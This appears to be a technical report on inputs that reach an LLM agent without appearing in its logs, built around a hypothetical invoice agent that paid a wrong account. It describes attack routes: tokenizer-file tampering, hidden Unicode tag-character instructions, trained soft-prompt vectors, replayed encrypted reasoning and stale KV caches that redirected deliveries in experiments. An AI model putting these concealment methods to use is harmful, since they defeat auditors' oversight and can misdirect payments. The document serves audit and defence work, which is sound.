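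The same text can reach the model as different tokens without any tampering. A tokenizer might always encode "4471" as token IDs 12 and 3, but a model writing the number chooses one token at a time and can spell it with 8 and 9 instead. The model keeps working from 8 and 9 if the server continues from its cache, but receives 12 and 3 if the harness saves the text and sends it back on the next turn. If every string of one, two or three digits is a token, there are 7 ways to split a four-digit number and 81 ways to split an eight-digit one. A harness can also shift token boundaries by tokenizing parts of a prompt separately and then joining them.

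Control tokens create a more serious ambiguity. Models use these special tokens to mark, for example, where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and a log may print them as short strings of symbols. If a supplier types the same symbols into an invoice, the harness should encode them as ordinary characters, but a badly written one may convert them into the real control token. The supplier's text would then change the structure of the conversation, but the log can look the same as if it hadn't.

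Recording token IDs solves this problem if the auditor also has the right tokenizer. The tokenizer's vocabulary is usually a separate file that comes with the weights, and people rarely check it. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed that editing one entry in this file could change the web addresses and commands that a model passed to its tools. The model produced its usual token IDs, but the edited file turned one of them into different text. The edit didn't change the weights, so scanning them would have found nothing. Retraining a model on new data doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so the altered file carries over to later versions.

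On a self-run server, the model's publisher, the operator or anyone who gets in between them can change the tokenizer file. The invoice agent's log would then show the digits that reached the payment tool, but the model might have chosen different ones. But an edited entry affects every output that contains the same token, so the firm should find similar substitutions in other payments. It can also compare its copy of the file with the published one. Customers of a hosted model never handle the tokenizer file, and they usually don't see the input token IDs either.

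### Settings, routing and gateways

Sampling settings are among the easier inputs to log, and some providers no longer let customers change them. Anthropic rejects requests that set a non-default temperature on its newer models. Starting with the API version dated October 21, 2026, it rejects any request that includes a temperature, regardless of model. On a self-run server, the harness and the operator's defaults can still affect sampling.

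Some settings also affect the prompt. Anthropic lets developers choose an effort level, which determines how much work the model puts into a response, and its server writes that level into the prompt. An auditor who has all the messages but not the effort level is missing part of the model's input. If a developer turns reasoning on or off partway through a turn, the server disables reasoning for that request without returning an error.

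The harness, a gateway or the provider may route a request to another model when the first is busy or declines to answer. A log that records only the requested model's name will miss a switch made further along. Switching can also remove input, because only certain Claude models can read each other's encrypted reasoning, and the server drops the blocks that the new model cannot read. Anthropic's own platform currently keeps the earlier reasoning when a conversation moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, but drops it when the conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. The client sends the same blocks and gets no error in either case, so its log looks the same.

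Gateways, which pass requests on to several providers, may make further changes. Poixe, a gateway that spreads its traffic over many accounts, strips encrypted reasoning from requests because a block created under one account fails under another. The model never receives that reasoning, even if the harness saved it and sent it correctly. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway that can use a separate model, chosen by whoever configures the gateway, to summarise a long conversation, and then insert the summary at the start of the prompt.

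Lampson's rule is that a confined program stays confined only if every untrusted program it calls is also confined. Similarly, a harness's log can be complete only if each service between the harness and the model either leaves the request unchanged or records what it changed.

### Items the deployer carries but cannot read

Some unlogged inputs pass through the deployer's systems in encrypted form. A provider's server may not store a conversation between requests, so the client has to send back whatever the model needs, and providers encrypt some of it. OpenAI returns its models' reasoning encrypted if the developer requests it. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning, often leaving the accompanying text field empty. For *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna opened the session logs on a local machine and found a 600-character encrypted signature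 where the reasoning should have been. If a developer fills in the empty text field before sending the encrypted reasoning back, Anthropic's server ignores the added text. A log could therefore contain plausible reasoning that the model never received.

The encryption seems sound. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tried to read or alter encrypted reasoning blocks and could do neither. Green then raised the possibility that someone could replay a genuine block in the wrong order, in another conversation or from another account. The model would then be acting on reasoning from a different case. Anthropic's most recent models have checks against this. If the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed, every reasoning block after the change fails the check, and the server may reject the request. Blocks from several of these models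 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it.

Compaction can hide much more. When a conversation grows too long, the provider's server condenses the older part and continues from the shorter version. OpenAI returns this version as an encrypted item not meant for people to read. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item for the Grok models and tells developers to pass it back unmodified. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a web page for a dog-petting café, and the compacted conversation consists of that request in plain text followed by an encrypted string. The usage figures show 438 output tokens. According to Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway*, the encrypted item replaces everything except the user's messages. For the invoice agent, that could include every supplier it had looked up.

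The encrypted item can also affect what the agent can do. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction stores the tool's description inside the item, and the model can still call the tool on later turns. A reader of the next request could see the agent use a tool that no readable part of the request mentions. OpenAI also lets developers delete everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small, so a firm that saves only its current requests would lose the readable originals. Keeping them would let the firm see what the server condensed, but not what the condensed version retained.

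According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude compacts a conversation by writing a summary on the server, either when the developer requests one or when the conversation passes a set length. Developers can replace the default instructions for writing the summary, so those instructions belong in the record too.

The problem also affects safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute explains that Inspect, its open-source framework for evaluating models, can leave compaction to the provider, which then returns a provider-specific representation. Evaluators who use this option may be unable to read part of the tested model's input.

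A related option leaves even less in the client's log. A developer using OpenAI's service can send only the new user message and the ID of a previous response, and the server supplies the rest of the conversation. The client's log of that request contains only the new message, even if the model received a hundred messages.

### Text that is logged but invisible

Some text is in the log but doesn't show on the auditor's screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes zero-width characters and a set of invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters and digits. An invoice could contain an instruction written in tag characters, which a model might be able to read while a person looking at the log sees a blank space. The log is still complete in this case, so the auditor can recover the instruction from it.

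This casts doubt on the auditor's search for 9023 in the invoice agent's case. If the number appeared outside the payment call with a zero-width space between the 0 and the 2, it would look normal on screen and an ordinary search would miss it. Full-width digits, which are common in East Asian text, can also defeat a search. Standard Unicode normalization converts full-width digits to ordinary ones but leaves zero-width spaces and tag characters in place. It is safer to print the numeric code of every character and examine any that don't belong in an invoice.

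If the logging software strips unusual characters before saving the text, an instruction written in those characters reaches the model but doesn't appear in the log. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the log holds the characters exactly as the harness sent them.

### The matrix for the invoice agent

The matrix below covers both a firm that runs its own model and one that rents a hosted model, because the paths differ between the two. The last column shows whether each path could explain why the agent paid an account ending in 9023.

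| Path | Who or what can change it | Usual log shows it? | Where it exists | Could it explain 9023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied vectors | Harness or proxy | No | Self-run | Possibly, if the server accepts them |
| Resized image or converted audio | Supplier, or anyone who can alter the file | File name or link at most | Both | Yes, if the invoice was a scan |
| Retained KV cache | Earlier turns, serving code | No | Both | Yes, if it held an earlier payment to 9023 |
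| Latent handoff | Sending model and its inputs | No | Self-run, or inside a provider | Yes, if another agent read the invoice first |
| Adapter or steering vector | Server operator | Adapter name at most | Self-run, or inside a provider | Possibly, but other payments would probably change too |
| Token IDs | Tokenizer, harness, model's own output | No | Both | Could tip a close choice |
| Tokenizer file | Publisher or operator | No | Self-run, or inside a provider | Yes, with similar errors in other payments |
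| Sampling settings | Harness or operator; fixed on newer Claude models | Often | Both | Could make a slip likelier, but not supply the number |
| Routing | Harness, gateway or provider | Requested model at most | Both | Unlikely by itself |
| Encrypted reasoning | Provider writes it; harness or gateway can drop it | Present but unreadable | Mainly hosted | Yes, if earlier reasoning contained the number |
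| Compacted history | Provider or gateway | Often unreadable | Both | Yes, if it covered an earlier supplier |
| Invisible characters | Supplier, or any source the agent reads | Yes, but not on screen | Both | Yes |

Invisible characters are the easiest path to check because the auditor already has the log. If that search finds nothing and the firm rents its model, the most likely paths are compacted history, encrypted reasoning and, if the merchant sent a scan, the image. The firm would need the provider's help to read the encrypted items. If the firm runs its own server, its staff can inspect the start-up command, the adapter and tokenizer files and any saved requests themselves. The KV cache may already be gone, since a server normally discards it when the session ends or when it needs the memory for something else.

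## Estimating how much an unlogged path can carry

The invoice agent's matrix lists twelve paths, and some can carry far more information than others. A router's choice between two models carries at most one bit, while a scanned invoice can hold millions of bits. An auditor who estimates each path's capacity can tell which ones could have carried a whole account number and which could only have influenced a choice.

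### Capacity and influence

The capacity of a path is the most information, in bits, that it can reliably carry per use. Take a record r, and let S range over all the conditioning states consistent with it. The capacity for an output Y is

C(r) = max I(Y; S | R = r)

where the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to those states. The unlogged influence uses the same formula with the probabilities that actually occur. Capacity uses the ones that someone would choose to control the output as fully as possible, so the influence can't exceed it.

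The stale cache that redirected one payment in a thousand had an influence of about 0.011 bits. Its capacity is a full bit, because someone who controlled the cache could decide which account received the payment every time. If the stale data redirects the payment only half the time, the capacity drops to about 0.32 bits.

An auditor will rarely know enough to calculate C(r) exactly, but counting gives an upper limit. If N states are consistent with the record, neither H(S | R = r) nor C(r) can exceed log₂ N. If the output has only M possible values, C(r) can't exceed log₂ M either. For example, a setting with five levels carries at most about 2.3 bits per use. If account numbers have ten digits, the choice of account can reflect at most about 33 bits of hidden input, however large that input is.

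### The old limits on covert channels

Designers of secure computers have long had to accept small leaks of information. Even an error message denying access to a file carries some information (Millen, 1987). The US Department of Defense (1985) therefore included numerical limits on leaks in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for computers that handle sensitive data.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short chapter, classes any channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since removing them can be very costly. It also recommends that, wherever possible, the system be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

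Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, turned this into a policy. Developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less where possible, audit any that are still above 0.1, and ignore those below it. This is stricter than the standard's own chapter, which doesn't ask developers to eliminate channels as slow as 0.1 bits per second. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the figures 0.1 and 1.

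The guide calculates a channel's rate as

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t

as t grows, where N(t) is the number of different messages that the sender could get through in exactly t seconds. The calculation assumes no noise and no competing programs, because the aim is to find the maximum. On an IBM PS/2, a personal computer of the time, a program could signal 47.6 bits per second by filling and emptying the system's table of files in use. Another channel, which relied on the system's refusal to delete a directory that still had files in it, managed only 0.5 bits per second.

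These limits are no longer in force. The standard is part of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), whose catalogue entry gives a withdrawal date of January 1, 2000. The current US catalogue of security controls still has an entry on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*. That control includes estimating each channel's maximum bandwidth but sets no limit, and none of the catalogue's standard baselines requires it.

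### How much text fits into one vector

The simplest upper limit on how much a soft input can carry comes from the size of the vector. An input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that gives 65,536 bits. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. One vector therefore has enough bits to specify about 3,860 tokens.

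How much of that room the model can use has to be measured experimentally. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) did this for several models in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They used prompt tuning, training a separate one-vector soft prompt for each text until the model predicted that text as well as possible. They tested each text length on 50 passages from old books and counted a length as successful if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right.

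Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words, from a single vector. It did equally well on fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorization alone doesn't explain the result. When the words were drawn at random from a list of 100,000, it reproduced 792 tokens.

A language model can predict some ordinary text without help, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured what the vector added. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, that token takes three bits to encode, and the total for a text is the sum over its tokens. The information gain is how much the vector reduces that total. For Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 4,866 bits on books, 4,769 on fan fiction and 4,541 on random words. The limit thus depends on how hard a text is for the model to predict rather than on its length.

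The gain on books is about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues measure capacity use in tokens instead and get about 28%: the vector let the model get 1,094 more tokens right, out of a theoretical 3,860. The token figure is higher because the theoretical limit assumes 17 bits per token, while each extra token in the books needed only about 4.4.

More vectors hold more text. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, one vector held 512 tokens and sixteen held 7,168, which is close to proportional. Sixteen placeholder tokens in a log could therefore stand in for a document of several thousand words.

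### Why 99% accuracy can mean total failure

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, even if its own last prediction had been wrong. An agent in use has to continue from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and then let the model generate freely, always choosing the most likely token.

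The result depended on a handful of errors. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568-token texts, the model predicted 99.07% of tokens correctly when given the true preceding text, but only 0.4% of tokens matched when it generated freely. The errors it made with the true text were concentrated at the start, and every text had mistakes in both of its first two tokens, so in free generation the model was continuing a different text from then on.

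Another of the paper's tables gives 40.4% for what looks like the same test. The two results are compatible once the accuracies become counts of wrong tokens. A third set of runs falls between them:

| Accuracy with true text supplied | Wrong tokens per 1,568-token text | Accuracy in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.07% | About 15 | 0.4% |
| 99.72% | About 4 | 1.3% |
| 99.96% | About 0.6 | 40.4% |

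When the average is 0.6 errors per text, many texts have none and can be reproduced in full. The 40.4% figure has a standard deviation of 48.6 percentage points, close to what would result if two in five texts were reproduced perfectly and the rest failed completely. Training for the first row probably stopped soon after reaching 99%, which would have left errors in every text.

Tarasov and colleagues then trained vectors to make the model reproduce a text exactly. They started with the text's first token and adjusted the vector until the model produced it. They added one token at a time, continuing from the previous vector, and stopped when they could no longer get every token right within a fixed number of training steps. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380), with an information gain of 4,391 bits.

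The paper's main results list free generation from these vectors as 100% accurate, but an appendix shows that ordinary generation recovered only 68.5% because of rounding. Training stopped as soon as the correct token scored barely higher than the runner-up. The software adds numbers in a different order for texts of different lengths, and the tiny differences that result can make the runner-up score higher. Generating with the same fixed length used in training restored most of the lost tokens.

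Someone who controls the vector but not the serving software would need a message that ordinary generation reproduces reliably. When Tarasov and colleagues required the correct token to have a clear lead and gave extra weight to tokens that fell short, ordinary generation reached 100% accuracy, but the average length dropped to 700 tokens. At the earlier rate of about three bits per token, that is roughly 2,100 bits.

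None of these figures is an upper limit. In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues also trained the vector to keep the model's internal states close to those it has when reading ordinary text, which raised the gain to 5,605 bits. A better search might raise it further. An auditor arguing that a vector could not have carried something should therefore use 65,536 bits, and use the measured figures only to show what a vector can carry.

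Packing text into a vector also damaged the model's other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 61.9% to 40.8% when a vector encoding the passage was inserted before the passage itself in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model scored 63.2% without a vector and 48.1% with one that encoded only the worked examples. When the vector encoded the question too, the model wrote no valid answers. A random vector barely changed the score, so the damage came from the training.

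The invoice agent looked up the right supplier and made a well-formed payment call, so a vector packed with text is an unlikely explanation. That doesn't rule out other soft inputs. Tarasov and colleagues trained most of their vectors only to make a model recite text, whereas Khashabi and colleagues' disguised prompts performed their tasks with little loss. An attacker who wanted one wrong payment would presumably train the input to produce that payment and normal behaviour everywhere else.

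### From bits per request to bits per second

Dividing the bits per request by the time between requests gives a rate that can be compared with the old limits. Suppose the invoice agent pays one invoice every 30 seconds, and its prompt for each invoice contains one soft input.

| What the hidden input carries | Bits per request | Bits per second | Old classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the vector has room for | 65,536 | 2,185 | High |
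| Gain measured on books | 4,866 | 162 | High |
| Text that survives ordinary generation | About 2,100 | 70 | Above the acceptable rate |
| A ten-digit account number | 33 | 1.1 | Just above the acceptable rate |
| A choice between two accounts | 1 | 0.03 | Too slow to audit |

One vector per invoice is enough to exceed 100 bits per second, the old limit for a high-bandwidth channel, at least by the measure Kuratov and colleagues used. Slowing the agent down would hardly help, because at 4,866 bits per request it would have to wait 81 minutes between invoices to get down to 1 bit per second. The sturdier text stays below the limit with one vector but would exceed it with two.

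The first three rows assume that the agent's output is long enough to reflect what the vector carries. If the hidden input can affect only the account number, the rate can't exceed 1.1 bits per second, even with a thousand vectors in the prompt.

### What a single bit can do

The last row of the table describes the payment that went wrong, which lost the firm €18,400. If a hidden input switched the agent from one account to another, it needed to carry only one bit. Under Gligor's policy, a channel that slow isn't worth auditing.

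The old limits were meant for a different problem, programs that leak secrets a little at a time. The damage from such a leak grows with the number of bits, so limiting the rate makes sense. Even so, Gligor shows that no single limit suits every secret. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes, and a safe limit for a key that stays in use for eight hours would be about 0.002 bits per second. But if a system holds 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which Gligor considers negligible.

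The damage a hidden input can do depends on the action it steers. An example in Gligor's guide closely resembles the invoice agent. A user who isn't trusted to issue payments sends instructions through a covert channel to malicious code in an accounts-payable program, which then prints cheques it shouldn't. The guide gives no safe bandwidth for this case, and it is hard to see what one would be.

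A rate is also a poor measure of a stale cache, because it describes a channel that can keep going, while a stale cache may affect one payment and then disappear. Gligor calls channels that stop after a fixed amount of data "transient" and treats them as a threat only if that amount is large, but for an agent that moves money, even a single bit can be a threat.

A path with low capacity can still do harm. Only a capacity of zero, which amounts to noninterference, rules that out. A high capacity doesn't show that a path did any harm. A colour scan of an invoice still has room for 8.4 million bits after the server shrinks it to 500 by 700 pixels, and nearly all such scans are harmless.

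### What capacity is still good for

One bit is enough to choose between two stored account numbers but not to transmit either one. Either the number ending in 9023 was already stored somewhere, perhaps in the weights, an adapter or the harness, or a hidden path carried all 33 bits of it. A setting with five levels could not have carried that much in a single request. If the auditor can show that the number was not already stored anywhere, they can rule out the small paths as its source, though one of them could still have triggered its use.

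Gligor advises adding up the bandwidths of channels that work in parallel, and the amounts carried by repeated uses of one channel should be added up too. A five-level setting that changes on every request could convey a ten-digit number in fifteen requests, if something keeps track of the earlier values.

An auditor can also use capacity to rule out bulk transfer. Suppose someone suggests that a hidden vector gave the agent an entire false supplier register, with random ten-digit account numbers for 10,000 suppliers. That would take about 330,000 bits, five times what one vector can store, so the auditor can reject the idea without knowing how the model reads vectors. Six vectors could hold the register in principle, but the experiments give no evidence that a model could use all of that capacity.

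An auditor can use the same sums to decide roughly which paths to examine first. Cached state belongs near the top because it has entries at every layer. When Tarasov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer, Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed texts of 8,192 tokens without error, and the researchers ran out of memory before they found a limit. A scanned image and a long compacted history also have ample room for an account number. Effort levels and routing can carry only a few bits per request, so an auditor looking for the source of 9023 can leave them until later. But a single bit may have been enough to make the agent use the number, so an auditor investigating why it did so can't put them off.

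## Testing whether unlogged state changed a decision

A hidden channel that could carry an account number may still not have affected the payment. To find out, an auditor has to rerun the model, changing the hidden input while keeping everything in the log the same.

### Noninterference as an experiment

Computer security has had a definition for this comparison for decades. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a machine that several groups of people use. Group G does not interfere with group H if nothing that G's members do affects what H's members see. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, out(w, u) what user u sees afterwards, and P(w) the same sequence without G's commands. The condition is

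out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the removal of commands a purge and describes the comparison as an experiment. An observer gives the machine one more command and tries to tell from the response whether the purged commands ever happened.

If software lets people reject an agent's draft, the agent should behave as if a rejected draft had never existed. A single log can't show whether it does, because checking this requires comparing a run with the rejected draft to a run without it.

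A language model satisfies noninterference if, for every logged input, changing the hidden input never changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. A practical test keeps the logged input fixed, tries a few values of the hidden input and compares the outputs. A single difference that isn't due to random sampling disproves noninterference.

### A rejected branch that stayed in the cache

Zhang and Yang ran this test on an agent whose task was to deliver a confidential summary of revenue and customer data. The system prompt named "finance-desk" as the approved recipient. The agent then explored a tentative branch whose text named another recipient, "red-canary". The application rejected the branch and deleted it from the transcript, but the session kept its KV cache. Finally, the application prompted the agent to choose a recipient and deliver the summary, and a test tool recorded where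 it went.

They ran each case in four versions, or arms:

| Arm | Cache before the final request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | System prompt, task and rejected text | Reproduces the fault |
| Fresh | System prompt and task only | Tests a rebuilt cache |
| Cold | None; the model processes the prompt, task and request in one pass | Tests a full restart |
| Text present | None; as in the cold arm, but with the rejected text put back | Shows the text's ordinary effect |

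The model received identical tokens at the final step in the stale and fresh arms, and none of them named red-canary. Zhang and Yang checked this in every case, so any difference between the two arms had to come from the cache.

Zhang and Yang used seven open-weight models from seven families, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. The rejected text arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message. Its wording was neutral (it only stated a recipient), suggestive (it proposed that recipient as the default) or imperative. Seven models, three kinds of message and three wordings make 63 combinations, which they call cells. Each cell had a matching control in which the rejected text named finance-desk.

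The summary went to red-canary in 25 of the 63 cells with the stale cache, and in none with a fresh cache or a cold start. None of the controls went wrong. Imperative wording changed the recipient in 10 of 21 cells, but suggestive wording also did so in 8 of 21 and neutral wording in 7 of 21.

The text-present arm matched the stale arm in all 63 cells. This was almost guaranteed, because the stale cache holds the same keys and values the model would compute from the rejected text, so adding the final request to it amounts to running the text-present arm in two steps. The match confirms that the experiment worked as intended. It also means an auditor can predict how the model would respond with a stale cache by putting the deleted text back into an ordinary prompt.

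The models differed greatly in how often the stale cache changed the action. The table shows the number of cells, out of nine, in which it did, and includes two further experiments, one with a warning in the system prompt and one in which the agent made payments.

| Model | Delivery | Delivery with warning | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 | 2 | 9 |
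| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model never sent the summary to red-canary, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Zhang and Yang tested separately, did so in all nine cells. The figure of 25 out of 63 is also not a failure rate for agents in general, because each model faced nine variations of one task, and adding another resistant model would have lowered the proportion.

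In the main experiment, the models always chose the most likely token, so each cell had a fixed result. Zhang and Yang also sampled randomly from Phi-3.5-mini, using matched seeds for the stale and fresh arms. At a temperature of 0.7, the model sent the summary to red-canary in 178 of 180 samples with the stale cache and in none with the fresh cache.

The stale cache is longer than the fresh one, so the final request comes later in the sequence, and that shift might have changed the model's choice. To check, Zhang and Yang retested the four affected models, replacing only the tokens that named red-canary with the same number of neutral tokens. The cache length and all other positions stayed the same. All 25 wrong deliveries disappeared, so the name in the cache caused them, not the shift in position.

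### Why an official rollback did not help

To address the objection that they had built the fault themselves by handling the cache directly, the researchers repeated the test with the ordinary cache-reuse feature of Hugging Face's transformers library, deleting the rejected branch only from the list of messages. The results on three models followed the same pattern, with nine, nine and zero wrong deliveries.

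Zhang and Yang then used LangGraph, a popular agent framework that saves checkpoints of an agent's state and lets developers return to them. They removed the branch with LangGraph's own rollback function and confirmed that the saved state contained red-canary before the rollback but not afterwards. The summary still went to red-canary in 25 of 45 cells. This proportion is higher than in the main experiment only because they left out Phi-4 and Seed-OSS, which had never failed.

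LangGraph restored the messages, as it guarantees. Its guarantee does not cover the model server's cache, and Zhang and Yang had connected it to a server that kept a separate cache for each session. The fault came from combining the two, so reviewing either component alone could easily miss it.

### Repairs and their cost

Three repairs worked in all 36 cells for the four affected models. The application can rebuild the cache from the remaining transcript, cut the cache back to its length before the rejected branch, or restore a copy it saved before the branch began. Rebuilding also fixed every LangGraph case.

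On the server that Zhang and Yang measured, processing n tokens took about

t(n) = 16.17 + 0.0127n milliseconds

for prompts of up to 960 tokens. Rebuilding a 960-token cache would therefore take about 28 milliseconds. They extended this line to estimate the cost in larger systems and compared it with clearing every cache on the server:

| Situation | Rebuild one session | Clear all caches |
|---|---|---|
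| 64 customers sharing a server | 101 ms | 6,481 ms |
| 32 customers with long agent sessions | 2,301 ms | 73,620 ms |
| One session of 128,000 tokens | 1,620 ms | 1,620 ms |

These figures are estimates, not measurements, and are probably too low because processing time grows faster than prompt length. The totals for clearing all caches are the estimate for one session multiplied by the number of customers. Zhang and Yang did not compare the speed of rebuilding with that of the other two repairs, but a two-second wait is a minor delay before paying an €18,400 invoice.

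Cutting the cache back works because the rejected branch is the last thing in it. Text in the middle is harder to remove because the model has already used it to compute the keys and values for everything that follows. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that when only one field's cached entries were replaced to correct it, the model's decision still followed the old value. Recomputing everything after the field fixed this. *KVEraser* (2026) replaces the unwanted entries with trained ones that steer the model away from the erased text. This nearly eliminated the text's effect in controlled tests, but the later entries still reflect it, so an auditor shouldn't treat such a cache as equivalent to one that never contained the text.

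A warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for any of these repairs. Zhang and Yang instructed the models to ignore content from rejected branches and deliver only to the approved recipient. Across five models, this reduced wrong deliveries from 25 of 45 cells to 14. The warning is hard to apply because the cache doesn't label the text that the application rejected. The model processed that text before the rejection, and the rejection changed only the transcript. The model therefore can't distinguish a cached tool result that names red-canary from one the warning doesn't cover.

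### Which servers are exposed

The fault can occur only if a server or application keeps a session's cache and adds each new turn to it. Many servers instead look up cached data by its exact content. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each block from its tokens, all the tokens before it, and details such as the adapter and any images. The server reuses a block only if a new request produces the same hash.

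If an application deletes a rejected draft from its prompt, the hashes change from the first block that contained any of the draft, and the server recomputes the prompt from there. The draft's old blocks may still be in memory, but no request without the draft will match them. SGLang, another open-source serving program, also matches caches against the incoming tokens. The llama.cpp server does too, unless an application saves a session's cache and restores it after deleting the draft.

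Zhang and Yang list hosted providers' internal caches as unknown. According to vLLM's documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic use prefix caching, but that doesn't establish how every feature of their services handles a session.

The exemption also depends on the cache working as designed. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang manage cached blocks and reports eight more. In one SGLang bug, the server marked a block as free although its index still listed the block under the prefix "It is". Another request then overwrote the block with keys and values for "I see". A later request beginning with "It is" would match the index correctly but receive the wrong contents. The KVGuard tool detects such errors where they begin, but it is meant for testing and debugging rather than for permanent use on live servers. An auditor should therefore find out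 which version of the serving software ran and which bugs it had.

### Separating a cache effect from numerical noise

Outputs can differ between two runs even when nothing hidden has changed. The rounding differences that spoiled some of Tarasov and colleagues' reconstructed texts also arise when a server groups a request with different requests from one run to the next. They can again change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

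Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a check for this into a tool that searches for serving bugs. It reruns a suspicious request and finds the first token that differs. It then calculates

Δ = log p(new token) − log p(original token)

using the probabilities from the rerun. If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, the tool treats the difference as noise. Suppose the rerun gives the first digits of 4471 a probability of 0.41 and those of 9023 a probability of 0.40. Δ is then about 0.02, so rounding could explain the change. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.2 and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

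The check doesn't settle every case. Zhao and colleagues reported a vLLM bug in which one request corrupted another's cache and changed its answers to maths problems. An ordinary request run alongside it did not have this effect. But according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141*, an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the bug's existence is disputed. A third party suggested that normal grouping of requests could explain the differences, and the proposed patch did not fix the problem. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, still listed the bug as disputed in late August.

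To help separate a cache effect from noise, an auditor can run the fresh arm several times under different server loads. The spread in the probabilities shows how much noise to expect. If the stale arm's probabilities fall well outside that range, that is evidence of a cache effect, even if both arms produce the same account number.

### Text that cannot affect the output

Testing outputs can miss an influence, but under some conditions an auditor can prove that there is none. Rushby's method checks single steps instead of every possible sequence of commands. If two states look alike to an observer, they must produce the same output for that observer and still look alike after the same command. Commands from anyone who shouldn't interfere must also leave the observer's view unchanged. If each step meets these conditions, so does any sequence of steps.

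In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) uses a similar argument for a marked span of text inside a prompt. The server stops every token outside the span from attending to tokens inside it, at every layer. At the input, the vectors outside the span don't depend on the words inside it. If that is true at one layer, it is also true at the next, because attention is the only route out of the span and the server has blocked it. The words in the span therefore cannot affect anything outside it. Models that also carry information forward in a recurrent state have a second route, which takes an extra step to block.

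Russinovich replaced the text in the blocked span and compared all the model's internal values outside it. They were identical in ten models of 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. A bit-for-bit match requires replacement text of the same length and position, and a deterministic computation that other requests on the server don't affect. In a simpler test, the span contained facts that appeared nowhere else. The ordinary models answered all eight questions about them, and the same models with the span blocked answered none. Eight questions are weak evidence on their own, but the exact comparison checks whether the server meets the conditions of a proof that covers any replacement text of the same length.

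A span's length can still carry information. If a span can have 32 different lengths, someone could send up to five bits by choosing the length.

A blocked span appears in the log but cannot affect the agent's decision. If the firm's server blocked the free-text notes on invoices, a note telling the agent to pay 9023 would look like the cause of the wrong payment but could not have been. The auditor therefore needs to know which spans the server blocked.

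### The test for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm runs its own model and its approval system contains a draft payment to 9023 that a clerk rejected shortly before the wrong payment. The harness deleted the draft from the transcript, which would explain why a search found nothing. The auditor suspects that the draft stayed in the session's cache and can test this with six runs:

| Run | Cache and input |
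|---|---|
| Saved | The session's own cache, if anyone kept a copy |
| Fresh | A cache rebuilt from the transcript |
| Cold | No cache; the transcript in one pass |
| Text present | No cache; the transcript with the rejected draft put back |
| Digits changed | As in the text-present run, but with another account number of the same token length in the draft |
| Noise | The fresh run repeated under different server loads |

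Each run must use the same final request, weights, adapters, tokenizer file and settings. The auditor should calculate the probability that the model writes 9023's full account number by multiplying the probabilities of the number's tokens. An auditor who relied on one sampled payment instead could mistake random variation for an effect of the cache.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Saved run favours 9023; fresh and cold runs favour 4471 | The cache changed the payment |
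| Saved run favours 9023; text-present run favours 4471 | The cache contained something other than this draft |
| Every run favours 9023 | The cause is something the runs share, such as the weights or an adapter |
| Every run favours 4471 | The test did not reproduce the cause |
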